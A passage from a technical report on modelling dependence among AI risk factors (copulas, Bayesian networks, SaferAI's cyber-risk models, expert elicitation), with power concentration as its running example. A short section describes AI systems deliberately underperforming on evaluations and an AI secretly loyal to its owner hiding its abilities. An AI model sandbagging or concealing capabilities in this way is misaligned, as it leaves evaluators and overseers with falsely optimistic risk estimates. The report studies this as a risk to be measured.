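| Independence | 0 | 0 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Clayton | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50% | 0.02% |
| Gaussian | 0 | 0 | 0.13% | 0.13% |
| Student t, 4 degrees of freedom | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.29% | 0.29% |
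| Gumbel | 0 | 0.41 | 0.07% | 0.42% |

The coefficients come from short formulas. For the Clayton copula, λₗ is 2^(−1/θ), and for the Gumbel copula, λᵤ is 2 − 2^(1/θ). For the t copula, both are

λ = 2 × tᵥ₊₁(−√((ν + 1)(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ))),

where tᵥ₊₁ is the distribution function of the t distribution with one more degree of freedom.

Apart from the independence copula, the copulas in the table have the same overall dependence, yet the chance that both quantities exceed their 99th percentile is about 20 times higher under the Gumbel copula than under the Clayton. An analyst has to choose between them by considering how the extremes could arise. If an actor with a lead of several years could take over most of the state almost at will, long leads and high levels of AI in government would go together, and a Gumbel copula would be reasonable. A Clayton copula would fit better if the two quantities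 were most strongly linked when both were low. For example, a collapse in AI investment might keep both close to zero, while countries with very advanced AI might differ widely in how much of the state they hand over to it.

### Vine copulas

The standard copulas become restrictive with more than two quantities. The t copula allows a different correlation for each pair, but a single degrees-of-freedom parameter sets how heavy the tails are for every pair. In *The t Copula and Related Copulas*, Demarta and McNeil construct grouped and skewed versions that allow more variety.

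Vine copulas are more flexible still, because they build the joint distribution out of copulas that each link only two quantities. Tim Bedford and Roger Cooke, who also worked on the review by Werner and colleagues, developed the general form, known as a regular vine. Suppose we add the speed of AI progress S to the length of the lead L and the share of state functions G. One vine for these three quantities is

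c(S, L, G) = c(S, L) × c(S, G) × c(L, G | S),

where c is the density of a copula, which shows where its probability is concentrated. The first two terms link speed to the lead and speed to the use of AI in government. The last links the lead to the use of AI in government among futures with the same speed of progress. Each term can belong to a different family, so an analyst might use a Gumbel copula for speed and the lead and a Gaussian one for the other two.

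If the lead and the use of AI in government are independent once we know the speed of progress, the last term equals 1 and drops out. The vine then represents the same dependence as a network in which speed is the common cause. But the vine doesn't require speed to be a cause, and an analyst could put any of the three quantities at the center.

The drawback is the number of choices. Four quantities need six pair copulas, two of them conditional on one other quantity and one conditional on two others. Ten quantities need 45 pair copulas. Analysts usually also assume that a conditional copula stays the same whatever the value of the quantity it is conditional on. In the example, this would mean the link between long leads and AI in government is equally strong in slow and fast worlds, which may well be false.

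### The Gaussian copula in credit markets

The best-known application of copulas was in credit markets, and it ended badly. In 2000, the actuary David Li published a way to model the joint risk of default on many loans with a Gaussian copula. Banks adopted it to price collateralized debt obligations, securities backed by a pool of loans. A bank divides the pool's income into layers. Investors in the lowest layer lose money as soon as a few borrowers default, while those in the top layer lose money only if a large share of the pool defaults. The value of the top layer therefore depends on a tail probability.

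Li's model gave each loan a hidden score that determined when it would default, much like the scores in the four-factor example. Users often simplified it by assuming a single correlation for the whole pool. When American house prices fell and mortgage defaults rose together, securities that had seemed almost free of risk lost much of their value. The journalist Felix Salmon titled his account of Li's model "Recipe for Disaster: The Formula That Killed Wall Street".

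Paul Embrechts, Alexander McNeil and Daniel Straumann warned against this use of correlation in a 1999 article, the year before Li's paper. The course slides, which Embrechts and McNeil co-wrote, still list the belief that marginal distributions and a correlation determine the joint distribution as the first of three fallacies. As a counterexample, they plot data from a Gaussian and a Gumbel copula that have the same marginals and a correlation of 0.7 but quite different extremes. Embrechts and colleagues also note that Li's model uses a Gaussian copula, which has no tail dependence and so produces almost no joint defaults. Alternatives were available by 2001, when Philipp Schönbucher and Dirk Schubert proposed a default model using the family that includes the Clayton and Gumbel copulas.

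Defenders of quantitative finance reply that people misused the formula and gave it bad inputs. Embrechts and colleagues partly agree, arguing that quantitative methods help to manage risk when applied correctly and honestly. They quote the mathematician Steven Shreve's advice: "Don't blame the quants. Hire good ones instead and listen to them." Li's model could not correct for a default probability estimated from years of rising house prices.

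An invented example shows how much each kind of error can matter. Each loan in a very large pool has a 5% chance of default, and an investor loses money only if more than 20% of the loans default. The bank uses a Gaussian copula with a hidden correlation of 0.1.

| Assumptions | Chance that the investor loses money |
|---|---|
| The bank's model | 0.4% |
| Default probability of 10% instead of 5% | 6.3% |
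| Hidden correlation of 0.3 instead of 0.1 | 4.3% |
| t copula with 4 degrees of freedom instead of Gaussian | 5.4% |

Each change on its own raises the risk more than tenfold. The defenders are right that wrong inputs can do as much damage as a wrong formula, but a bank that had estimated both the default probability and the correlation perfectly could still have underestimated the risk by a factor of 14 because of the formula.

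An analyst modeling power concentration should therefore test all three assumptions. Careful estimates of the marginal probabilities do not make up for a copula chosen out of habit, and switching from the Gaussian copula to a more cautious one does not help much if those probabilities are far too low.

### Yes-or-no factors leave the copula open

Sklar's theorem guarantees that a copula exists, but Ignatieva and Platen state that it is unique only if the marginal distributions are continuous. Binary risk factors don't meet this condition. For two factors that each have a 20% probability of occurring, the only value of the copula that matters is C(0.8, 0.8), the probability that neither occurs. If the probability that both occur is 8%, that value is 0.68. Infinitely many copulas have this value at that point but differ elsewhere.

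The choice of copula family affects the result when there are more than two factors. In the four-factor example, a Gumbel copula with θ = 1.27 gives every pair a joint probability of 8%, as the Gaussian copula does, but it puts the chance that all four factors occur at 4.2%, compared with 2.6% for the Gaussian. Both values are well inside the range of 0 to 8% that the pairwise probabilities allow. A Clayton copula with the same pairwise probabilities gives 2.5%, close to the Gaussian value, so similar results from two families do not show that a third will give a similar result.

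Even exact probabilities for every combination of factors would determine the copula only at the points set by each factor's own probability. The rest of the copula matters if someone changes the definition of a factor. For example, if an analyst tightens the definitions of a large AI lead and of loyal AI in key posts until each has a probability of 1%, the Gaussian copula that gave the original pair a joint probability of 8% gives the stricter pair 0.10%, while the Gumbel copula gives it 0.28%. The original judgments provide no reason to prefer either figure.

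An analyst can avoid the problem by specifying the probabilities of the combinations directly, as in a scenario tree. A copula is more useful when each factor is defined by a threshold on an underlying quantity, such as the length of a lead, and the analyst wants to know how the result changes with the threshold.

### Estimating extreme dependence

Choosing a copula is easier in principle for continuous quantities, because data can show which one fits, but the data are scarcest where the copulas differ most. In the five-stock example, if days are independent, a decade of about 2,600 trading days has an 82% chance of containing no joint extreme loss under the Gaussian copula and a 14% chance under the t copula. A decade without such a loss would therefore favour the Gaussian copula but could not rule out the t copula, even though the t copula implies ten times as many days with such losses.

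Statisticians also use less extreme observations, but these help only if the chosen family correctly describes how moderate values relate to extremes. *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences* finds that at moderate correlations, a t copula with many degrees of freedom is hard to distinguish from a Gaussian one. Even in finance, where prices are available daily, tail dependence of 5% or less is indistinguishable from zero at the usual confidence level.

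There are no such records for AI leads or AI-run governments. When data are missing, Perrier suggests borrowing "lookalike" distributions from similar processes. To model an AI system that picks goods in a warehouse, for example, an analyst could start with the known distribution for conventional robots, add a small chance of an extreme failure, and revise it as data arrive. This is a sensible way to obtain marginal distributions, but the copula would need a lookalike for the dependence too. It is hard to think of a past technology whose records would show how often a long lead coincides with control over the state.

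The copula's parameters therefore have to come from expert judgment. Werner and colleagues list copulas among the main techniques for modeling dependence directly, but found little guidance on how to obtain the necessary judgments from experts, except for Bayesian networks. Most forecasters can't estimate a hidden correlation by introspection, but they can answer questions that imply one. For example, a forecaster who gives loyal AI a probability of 20% overall and 40% given a large lead implies a hidden correlation of 0.44 under the Gaussian copula. The degrees of freedom are harder to elicit this way, because the questions concern events even rarer than a large lead.

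Touzet and colleagues say that one of the method's main drawbacks is the difficulty of selecting the right copula, and SaferAI does not use copulas in its quantitative models. An analyst who uses them can at least report results for several families. In the example of AI leads and AI in government, the chance that both exceed their 99th percentile ranges from 0.02% to 0.42%, depending on the family. The analyst doesn't need to choose a family if the decision would be the same anywhere in that range.

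### Copulas and policy

Like a scenario tree, a copula doesn't show why its quantities are dependent, so it can't predict the effect of an intervention.

Analysts can miss this limit because it is easy to replace one marginal distribution. Suppose lawmakers consider a rule that would prevent any AI lead from lasting more than 12 months. An analyst might represent the rule by cutting off the distribution of leads at 12 months and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The forecaster in the first example gave a 10% chance that AI runs more than 30% of state functions, and that chance would stay at 10%, since changing one marginal distribution never alters another. This is correct if fast progress causes both long leads and AI's spread through the state, and the rule doesn't slow that progress. But if long leads allow AI to spread through the state, the rule would lower the 10%, and the model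 would miss part of the rule's benefit.

In Perrier's supply chain, likewise, replacing the distribution for warehouse picking changes the total delay but not the distribution of delivery delays, even if the vans run late because parcels leave the warehouse late. An analyst who expects such an effect has to estimate it separately and revise the delivery distribution. Perrier also suggests changing the copula if introducing AI is likely to alter the correlations, which again requires a judgment about how one stage affects another.

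## How published AI risk models treat dependence

Most published AI risk models treat their parameters as independent, though their builders often think this is unwise. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* gives an example of the dependence these models omit. An AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it, so several steps of a cyberattack become easier at once.

The main obstacle to modeling dependence is the amount of work it takes. SaferAI's model of a ransomware attack on a small company has ten parameters, and experts had to estimate each at five levels of AI capability, or 50 estimates per round. If the dependence could also vary with capability, estimating it for all 45 pairs of parameters would take another 225 estimates. According to SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, the study of this one scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks even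 without those extra estimates.

The new parameters would also be very uncertain, but leaving them out doesn't remove that uncertainty. In the four-factor example, an analyst who knows only that the hidden correlation in a Gaussian copula lies between 0 and 0.7 would put the chance of all four factors between 0.16% and 6.3%. Assuming independence gives a single figure of 0.16%, which looks more precise but is the bottom of that range.

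### How SaferAI builds its models

In SaferAI's general method, Murray and colleagues calculate the expected yearly damage from one kind of attack by multiplying four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.

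These models divide each attack into steps and connect the steps with the AND and OR gates of a fault tree. SaferAI adds a CHOICE gate for attackers who must commit to one route. For example, a thief who smuggles data out through a hidden network channel may not be able to switch to using an insider with a USB stick.

The choice of gate partly determines how a model treats dependence. As an invented example, suppose two routes each have a 30% chance of success. If the attacker can try both and they are independent, the chance that at least one works is 51%. If the attacker must choose one, the chance of success is 30%. If both routes require the same stolen password, which the attacker has a 50% chance of getting, and each then independently works 60% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 42%. SaferAI's method covers the last case by calculating the shared step once instead of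 treating the routes as independent.

The method also allows a common parent, such as the attacker's skill, to influence several steps. Murray and colleagues mention copulas as an option when nobody can identify the cause of a dependence, but did not use them in the cyber models, for simplicity. They also tried to avoid dependence by leaving out steps whose outcome would change the path of the attack.

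### Steps that depend on earlier steps

The steps within an attack are dependent. Experts estimate the chance that each step succeeds given that the previous one did, and the model multiplies these conditional probabilities, as a scenario tree does.

The chain rule, however, requires each probability to be conditional on all the earlier steps. In the cyber paper, Murray and colleagues argue that conditioning on the previous step is enough, because the attack fails if any step fails. That reason is not quite sufficient. The outcome in the four-factor example also requires all four factors to occur, yet conditioning on only one earlier factor gives a joint probability of 1.3% instead of 2.6%.

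The shortcut works if nobody can reach a step without completing all the earlier ones, because success at the latest step then implies success at the rest. This is a reasonable description of many cyberattacks but a poor one of the factors behind power concentration, because oversight can fail even if nobody has a large AI lead.

The steps are also linked through AI capability. Experts estimate each step for an attacker whose AI can solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. The models use two benchmarks, Cybench (a set of hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (a set of real software vulnerabilities). Entering a known score accounts for some of the correlation between steps. If the score is uncertain, the user can instead enter a probability for each possible score, and the benchmark then acts as a common cause.

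That uncertainty can matter a lot in a long attack. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and each succeeds 90% of the time with strong AI and 70% of the time with weak AI. If strong and weak AI are equally likely, each step has an average success rate of 80%, and multiplying that rate across ten steps gives the whole attack an 11% chance of success. Calculating the chance separately for strong and weak AI and then averaging gives 19%.

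Murray and colleagues call their network "somewhat underparameterized". It gives the chance that the whole attack succeeds, but not the chance of one step given success at any other step. A defender who detects an intruder halfway through an attack therefore can't use the network to update the probabilities of all the other steps, which a complete Bayesian network would allow.

### Attackers, defenders and profits

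Murray and colleagues expect more people to attack when attacks are more likely to succeed, but their models don't include this link, which is the largest gap that SaferAI acknowledges.

Its effect on the average is easy to calculate. If N is the number of attackers, each making one attempt, and p is their chance of success, then

expected successes = (average N × average p) + covariance of N and p.

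The covariance is positive if N and p tend to be high together. For example, there might be a 50% chance of 100 attackers who each have a 2% chance of success, and a 50% chance of 300 attackers who each have a 6% chance. Multiplying the averages gives 200 × 4%, or 8 expected successes, but the correct figure is 10, the average of 2 in the first case and 18 in the second. Treating N and p as independent would also give the case with 18 expected successes a probability of 25% instead of 50%.

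The number of attackers and their chance of success may be negatively correlated if heavy losses lead companies to improve their security. For example, if 300 attackers with a 2% chance of success each and 100 attackers with a 6% chance are equally likely cases, both give six expected successes, fewer than the eight that independence implies.

A commenter on the SaferAI post raised both effects, suggesting that attacks might skyrocket once they became very profitable and that defenders might respond to large losses. The SaferAI team agreed, calling independence "a limiting assumption" of its models. The team replied in *Quantitative AI risk assessment* that copulas could represent such links, but experts would have to estimate more parameters, and poor estimates might do more harm than good.

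The commenter preferred to ask experts directly for the total damage, since they can take these interactions into account without anyone modeling them. The team replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that people asked for a total may each be imagining a different scenario. Both points seem right, and each method can be used to check the other. If experts consistently give a higher total than their own step-by-step estimates imply, the model may have left out a positive dependence. SaferAI hopes to collect both kinds of estimate and use the totals to calibrate the detailed models, but has so far lacked the time and money.

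Leaving out the link between success and the number of attackers also affects the advice drawn from a model. The cyber paper divides the increase in risk from AI among the four quantities in proportion to the logarithm of each one's increase. No single quantity is the main driver across all nine scenarios. Suppose AI makes attacks 1.5 times as likely to succeed, and this attracts twice as many attackers. The damage triples, and the method attributes 37% of the increase to better attacks and 63% to the number of attackers. If the extra attackers came only because attacks had become easier, better security could reverse the whole increase, and a defender who relied on the 37% figure would underestimate the value of that security.

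### Causes that affect many attacks at once

Some steps serve a whole campaign instead of a single attack. A criminal might research an industry once, write one piece of malware and send it to hundreds of companies. In one scenario, Murray and colleagues give these preparatory steps a 100% chance of success, because no attack happens without them. They recognise that preparation still varies in quality and suggest including any improvement from AI in the later steps.

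A model can give the right average damage while missing the dependence between victims. Suppose a campaign targets 100 companies, and each attack has a 10% chance of success. If the attacks are independent, the chance that at least 20 succeed is about 0.2%. Now suppose one campaign in ten has excellent malware that succeeds against 55% of companies on average, while the others succeed against 5%. The average across campaigns is still ten successful attacks, but the chance of at least 20 rises to about 10%.

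This kind of dependence would not change the cyber models' main result, expected yearly damage, but it would change the probability of an extremely bad year, which Murray and colleagues say decision-makers may care about more. They also warn that rare and very costly attacks are hard to capture because their experts estimated the uncertainty around average values.

Treating each step as either a success or a failure hides another common cause. An intruder might get into a network but leave traces that make detection more likely later. The model counts this as a success and uses the same probability for the next step whether or not the intruder left traces.

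A more worrying common cause is that tests may underestimate what AI systems can do. Evaluators may not try hard enough to draw out a system's capabilities, or the system may deliberately underperform (sandbagging). Murray and colleagues expect this possibility to outweigh every other parameter, because it would make all the risk models too optimistic at once. If it made each of the four quantities 20% too low, for example, their product would be 59% too low.

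The same problem would affect estimates of power concentration. An AI that is secretly loyal to its owner and hides its abilities from everyone else would make the owner's lead look smaller than it is, and might make an attempt to seize power look less feasible.

### Averaging experts before or after multiplying

Disagreement among experts can create dependence even if every expert considers the factors independent. Suppose one expert gives each of the four factors a 36% probability, and another gives each 4%. Their average for each factor is 20%, as in the four-factor example.

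An analyst could average first and then multiply, which gives 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. Alternatively, the analyst could multiply each expert's own numbers and average the results:

(0.36⁴ + 0.04⁴) / 2 = (1.68% + 0.0003%) / 2 = 0.84%.

| Outcome | Average, then calculate | Calculate, then average |
|---|---|---|
| All four factors | 0.16% | 0.84% |
| At least three | 2.7% | 6.8% |
| At least one | 59% | 49% |

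The numbers in the right-hand column match a common-cause network in which the hidden cause is which expert is right. Each factor is nine times as likely to occur under the first expert's view as under the second's. If both experts are equally credible at first, the occurrence of one factor raises the probability that the first expert is right from 50% to 90%, and the probability of any other factor from 20% to 33%.

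Averaging first discards this information. It replaces two very different views of the world with a single view in which every factor is known to have a 20% chance, so seeing three factors occur would not change the probability of the others.

Disagreement doesn't always raise the joint probability, though. Suppose the first expert gives 36% to A and B but 4% to C and D, and the second gives the reverse. The average for each factor is still 20%, but each expert's product is 0.02%, well below the 0.16% from multiplying the averages. Multiplying each expert's answers before averaging gives a higher result only if the same people tend to give high numbers for several factors. An analyst therefore has to keep each person's answers together, because the averages don't show this pattern.

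Geometric averages give the same result whether experts' probabilities are averaged before or after multiplying, but that result can still be much too low. If one expert gives each of four factors a 36% probability and another gives each 4%, the geometric average is 12% per factor, and 0.12⁴ is 0.02%, the same as the geometric average of the two experts' products. But if each expert has an even chance of being right, the probability of all four factors is 0.84%, about 40 times higher. The geometric average is too low because it weights the two products equally on a logarithmic scale.

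Each run of SaferAI's simulation picks one expert at random, draws every parameter from that expert's estimates and calculates the damage. The final distribution, built from many runs, is a mixture of the experts' separate views and corresponds to the right-hand column above.

Nine cybersecurity experts took part in the ransomware study. In their combined results, the average increase in damage from AI was above the 75th percentile of the simulated outcomes because a minority of very high outcomes pulled it up. A few experts giving high estimates throughout could produce this pattern, and so could a wide range for a single quantity.

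Murray and colleagues tested whether experts with unusual views were less confident by comparing the width of each expert's ranges with how far the expert was from the group's average. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38. Some outliers were therefore about as confident as everyone else, so giving more weight to confident experts would not reliably have reduced the outliers' influence.

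For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used a language model to play five experts. In the ransomware scenario, these simulated experts disagreed less than the human ones, which makes the dependence between the parameters weaker. If the two experts in the invented example had said 24% and 16%, averaging their products would give only 0.20%. The weaker dependence is reasonable if the narrower range reflects real knowledge, but five roles played by the same language model may share its errors.

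Errors shared across estimates also compound when analysts multiply those estimates. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. If the attackers, attempts and damage were all 70% lower, their product would be 97% lower. The largest gap between the human and simulated experts' estimates of the total increase in risk from AI was more than a factor of ten. Choosing between human and simulated experts can therefore affect the result as much as a strong dependence between factors.

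Drawing from one expert at a time still leaves out part of the dependence, because the simulation draws each expert's parameters separately. Suppose an expert thinks each of the four factors has a 36% chance if AI turns out to be very useful to plotters and a 4% chance if it does not, and considers both cases equally likely. The expert's joint probability is 0.84%. If the analyst records only that each factor has a probability of either 36% or 4%, and draws each one separately, the average result is 0.16% again. To avoid this, the analyst has to ask what the expert is uncertain about and add it to the model as a common cause.

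### Networks for setting risk thresholds

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes using a Bayesian network to estimate the probability of crossing a threshold. The model is meant to help decide whether an AI system has made cyberattacks intolerably dangerous. Most AI companies decide this by checking whether a system has passed a fixed level of capability.

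The network would include the abilities of AI systems, the behaviour of attackers and the strength of defences. In the white paper's phishing example, one variable is how much AI has increased the volume of attacks. It has four possible levels, and which one applies could depend on how available the AI tools are and how well current detection methods work.

The persuasiveness and volume of phishing attacks belong in one model because AI can increase both. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment in which fully automated phishing emails persuaded 54% of recipients to click. Emails by human experts did equally well, while ordinary phishing emails persuaded 12%. In another study, AI took an average of 29 seconds to build a basic phishing page. A model that estimated persuasiveness and volume separately would miss the cases in which both are high.

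Variables with several levels can also represent the partial successes that SaferAI's yes-or-no steps leave out, but they require larger probability tables. For example, if tool availability and detection each had three levels, there would be nine combinations. A four-level variable that depends on both would need three probabilities for each combination, or 27 in total, while a yes-or-no variable would need nine.

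SaferAI's current models hold defences constant as AI improves, whereas the Berkeley network would include countermeasures as variables. The network could therefore represent attacks increasing with AI capability but becoming less likely to succeed as detection improves. It would still need separate variables for each time period to show attackers and defenders responding to each other.

Estimates can also become dependent because they rely on the same evidence. Jackson and colleagues point out that industry reports may exaggerate threats such as phishing to create demand for security products. If analysts use the same reports to estimate the volume of attacks, their success rate and the damage they cause, all three estimates may be too high. The white paper recommends combining different kinds of sources. This helps only if the sources are independent, so five news articles based on one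 company's report should count as one source.

Testing the finished network is difficult because intolerable events have not happened yet. The white paper suggests several partial tests, including whether the network would have predicted known incidents from earlier data. The workshop report also suggests controlled studies that measure how much AI helps novices with a hacking task. To reveal dependence, such a study would have to give the same participants several tasks and record whether those who succeed at one also tend to succeed at the next. Testing a different group on each task would produce only a separate success rate for each.

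### Using several models

Workshop participants broadly agreed that the field should use several models instead of searching for a single best one. Different questions can also require different models. A regulator checking whether a risk exceeds a limit needs an accurate total, while an agency choosing between safeguards needs to know what causes the risk.

Comparing models can also show which assumptions matter. The workshop report gives the example of weather forecasting, where analysts average the forecasts of several models and give more weight to those that have predicted well. AI risk models have no comparable record of predictions, so the weights would have to come from judgment.

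Even rough weights show how risky it is to treat independence as the default. Suppose an analyst is 80% confident that the four factors are independent and gives 20% to the common-cause network. The chance that all four occur is then

0.8 × 0.16% + 0.2 × 2.6% = 0.65%.

That is four times the 0.16% obtained under independence, even though the analyst thinks independence is probably correct. An analyst who considers dependence only possible should therefore not report 0.16%.

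Agreement between models is reassuring only if the models could have disagreed, and models that all assume independence may give similar answers because they share a mistake. The workshop report encourages modelers to reuse components, such as standard lists of attack steps. Reuse saves effort and makes results easier to compare, but an error in a shared component will appear in every model that uses it.

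The workshop report suggests that agreement on the ranking of policies may matter more than agreement on the size of the risk. This is useful advice, but models that rank policies the same way can still differ widely on how much better one policy is. In the section on Bayesian networks, the first policy halves the chance of loyal AI in key posts only when AI progress is slow, and the second does so only when it is fast. The second policy ranks higher both in a model that assumes independence and in one with fast progress as a common cause. Under independence, it reduces the chance of all four factors occurring together 1.5 times as much as the first policy does. In the common-cause network, it reduces that chance more than 300 times as much. If the second policy cost twice as much as the first, it would be better value in the common-cause network but worse value under independence.

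### Adapting the models to power concentration

SaferAI's models and the Berkeley white paper deal with cyberattacks, and the workshop report covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and some kinds of loss of control. None of them estimates how strongly the risk factors for power concentration depend on each other, and neither does Forethought's coup report.

Murray and colleagues think the method suits risks with an identifiable actor, a sequence of steps and measurable harm. They make no such claim for diffuse risks such as labour market disruption. Parts of the method could apply to a coup, which has an actor and a sequence of steps. A gradual loss of the public's ability to understand events and act together would be much harder to model this way.

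Even for a coup, an analyst would have to decide what the steps are. Cybersecurity modelers can start from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of tactics that real attackers use. According to the workshop report, no equivalent exists for loss of control or harmful manipulation. A list of steps for an AI-enabled coup would likewise have to rely heavily on hypothetical cases.

SaferAI leaves out the link between the number of attackers and their chance of success. That link would probably matter more for coups than for phishing. The sender loses almost nothing when a phishing email fails, but plotters can be killed when a coup fails, so they have strong reasons to wait until they expect to win.

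Suppose that a leader is equally likely to have weak or strong loyal AI. With weak AI, the leader has a 5% chance of attempting a coup, and an attempt would have a 10% chance of success. With strong AI, these rise to 35% and 70%. The average chance of an attempt is 20%, and the average chance that an attempt would succeed is 40%, so multiplying the averages gives an 8% risk of a successful coup. The correct figure is

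0.5 × 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.35 × 0.70 = 0.125, or 12.5%.

The 40% gives equal weight to weak and strong AI, although leaders with strong AI would make seven out of eight attempts. Among all attempts, 62.5% succeed, and 20% × 62.5% gives the correct 12.5%. A forecaster might reasonably answer 40% when asked how likely a coup would be to succeed, but should answer 62.5% when asked how likely it would be to succeed if somebody attempted it.

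## How to ask forecasters for conditional probabilities

All three models require more than the four marginal probabilities. Of the 15 probabilities in the complete scenario tree, 14 are conditional. The common-cause network requires each factor's probability in fast and in slow worlds, and even the simplest copula requires a number for the strength of the dependence. There are no records of AI-enabled coups from which to calculate these numbers, so analysts have to ask forecasters.

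Werner, Hanea and Morales-Nápoles (2018), in *Eliciting Multivariate Uncertainty from Experts*, describe a structured procedure for eliciting probabilities from people. Adapted to risk factors, it has seven steps. The analyst defines the events and their dates. The forecaster draws the causal structure, gives marginal probabilities, and then gives conditional probabilities in both directions. The analyst checks whether the answers are coherent (don't contradict each other) and shows the forecaster the joint probabilities they imply. The forecaster then revises any answer that looks wrong.

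### Events, causes and marginal probabilities

A forecaster needs to know what would count as each event. "One actor gains a large AI lead" is unclear about who measures the lead and whether a secret one counts. A clearer definition could require one developer's best system to beat every rival's on a named set of tests for 12 months in a row. A conditional question combines two such definitions, and its wording should make clear that either event may come first, as in the scenario tree.

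The forecaster draws arrows from causes to effects before giving any numbers. People's knowledge of a subject tends to be scattered, and Werner and colleagues warn that forecasters who skip this step may overlook relevant things they know. The drawing also helps to explain disagreements. For example, one forecaster may draw an arrow from a large lead to loyal AI, while another draws arrows from fast progress to both. If one confident person is likely to dominate a group, each member can make a separate drawing.

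The next step is to ask for marginal probabilities, because forecasters who give the same conditional probability can disagree about how the events are related. Suppose two forecasters both give loyal AI a 30% chance if someone gains a large lead. If the first gives loyal AI a 10% chance overall, learning of the lead triples that estimate, while a second forecaster who gives it 30% overall is treating the two events as independent. Averaging the two conditional answers would hide this disagreement.

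Asking for everything in one session tires people, but a second session costs more and is harder to schedule. Protocols for single quantities usually recommend five to ten experts. Werner and colleagues found in their earlier review that only about 15% of studies that elicited dependence clearly had that many.

### Conditional questions and coherence checks

Conditional questions are easier to follow when they are phrased as counts. The analyst can ask the forecaster to imagine 1,000 versions of the decade, in 200 of which one actor gains a large lead. The analyst can then ask in how many of those 200 loyal AI fills key posts, and in how many of the other 800. With the invented probabilities from the four-factor example, the answers are 80 and 120.

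| | Loyal AI | No loyal AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large lead | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| No large lead | 120 | 680 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Filling in a table of joint probabilities is a useful check on forecasters' conditional probabilities. According to Werner and colleagues, the decision researchers Moskowitz and Sarin found that people gave incoherent conditional probabilities, and that providing such a table greatly improved their answers.

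The bottom row has to match the marginal probability that the forecaster gave earlier. As in the scenario tree, a forecaster who answers 20% instead of 15% for the case without a large lead implies an overall probability of 24%, which contradicts the original 20%. Perhaps the forecaster repeated the overall figure for that case. The forecaster can raise the overall probability to 24%, change the answer for the case without a large lead back to 15%, or lower the 40% to 20%, which would make the events independent. Changing the probability of a large lead doesn't help, because the other three answers are consistent only if a large lead is impossible.

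The Fréchet upper bound on a joint probability also sets a ceiling on each conditional probability:

P(B|A) ≤ P(B) / P(A).

The probability of B given A can't exceed the probability of B divided by the probability of A. If a large lead has a probability of 40% and loyal AI has 10%, loyal AI can't be more than 25% likely given a large lead. If A and B both have a probability of 20%, the maximum is 100%, which doesn't restrict the answer. There is also a minimum above zero when the probabilities of A and B add up to more than 100%. If A has a probability of 60% and B has 70%, they must occur together at least 30% of the time, so B is at least 50% likely given A.

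Asking in both directions provides another check, because

P(A|B) = P(A) × P(B|A) / P(B).

In the example, A and B have the same marginal probability, 20%, so the probability of B given A must equal the probability of A given B. A forecaster who answers 40% for the first and 70% for the second has implied two different joint probabilities, 8% and 14%. When the marginals differ, equal conditional probabilities are a warning sign of inconsistency.

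A forecaster's answers can each be possible on their own but contradict one another. In a Gaussian copula, if the hidden scores of A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and those of B and C also have a correlation of 0.9, the correlation between A and C can't be below 0.62. For yes-or-no factors, the linear program described earlier has no solution when the answers conflict. Software could prevent conflicts by showing the permitted range before each answer, but Werner and colleagues point out that this makes the questions less intuitive. Software could also adjust the answers automatically. The forecaster should then confirm that the adjusted numbers still match their original belief.

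### Showing the implied result

Coherent answers can still have consequences that the forecaster doesn't believe. With the tree's probabilities, the analyst would report that all four factors occur in 26 of the 1,000 decades, at least three in 98, and none in 530. A forecaster who finds 26 too high might cut the probability of an attempt to seize power, given the other three factors, from 59% to 30%. That lowers the count to 13, but it also lowers the overall probability of an attempt from 20% to 18.7%. The forecaster then has to accept the new marginal or raise the chance of an attempt on other branches.

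Experts can sometimes judge a model's results more easily than its inputs. When experts in nuclear safety studies refused to estimate certain model coefficients directly, analysts used probabilistic inversion, asking about quantities the experts could observe and working back to the coefficients. In an example described by Werner and colleagues, analysts asked how wide a plume of pollution would be at various distances downwind, instead of asking about the two parameters in the formula for its spread.

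The common-cause network allows the same approach. A forecaster who can't judge probabilities within "fast worlds" might still give fast progress a probability of 20%, each factor 20%, and both factors in any pair 8%. Each factor must then have a 60% chance in fast worlds and 10% in slow ones. But if the forecaster doesn't give a probability for fast progress, many networks fit the answers, and analysts need another rule to choose one, such as taking the distribution that adds the least information.

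### Formats for continuous quantities

For quantities such as the length of an AI lead and the share of state functions run by AI, the analyst can choose among several formats. Suppose the forecaster has already given a median for each. A conditional exceedance question then asks how likely the share is to be above its median if the lead is above its own. If the answer is q, the correlation under a Gaussian copula is

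ρ = sin(π × (q − ½)).

An answer of two in three gives sin(π/6), or 0.5. Other questions would express the same belief with different numbers.

| Question | Answer if independent | Answer if the correlation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the share above its median, if the lead is? | 50% | 67% |
| Are both above their medians? | 25% | 33% |
| Of two futures, does the one with the longer lead also have the larger share? | 50% | 67% |
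| What is the rank correlation? | 0 | 0.48 |
| If the lead is at its 90th percentile, what percentile do you expect for the share? | 50th | 69th |
| Is the share above its 95th percentile, if the lead is? | 5% | 24% |

The last row depends heavily on the copula family, as the comparison of tails showed. An analyst choosing a family therefore has to ask about several percentiles, while one who has already settled on the Gaussian copula needs only the median.

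The question about two futures asks for a concordance probability. In *Correlations and Copulas for Decision and Risk Analysis*, Clemen and Reilly (1999) illustrate it by asking how likely one randomly chosen man is to be shorter than another, given that he weighs less. This is easy to picture because there are many men. For an endangered tree frog with a single population, the forecaster would have to imagine a second, independent population with its own size and temperature. Clemen and Reilly suggest that the method may be less useful for one-time events such as an extinction.

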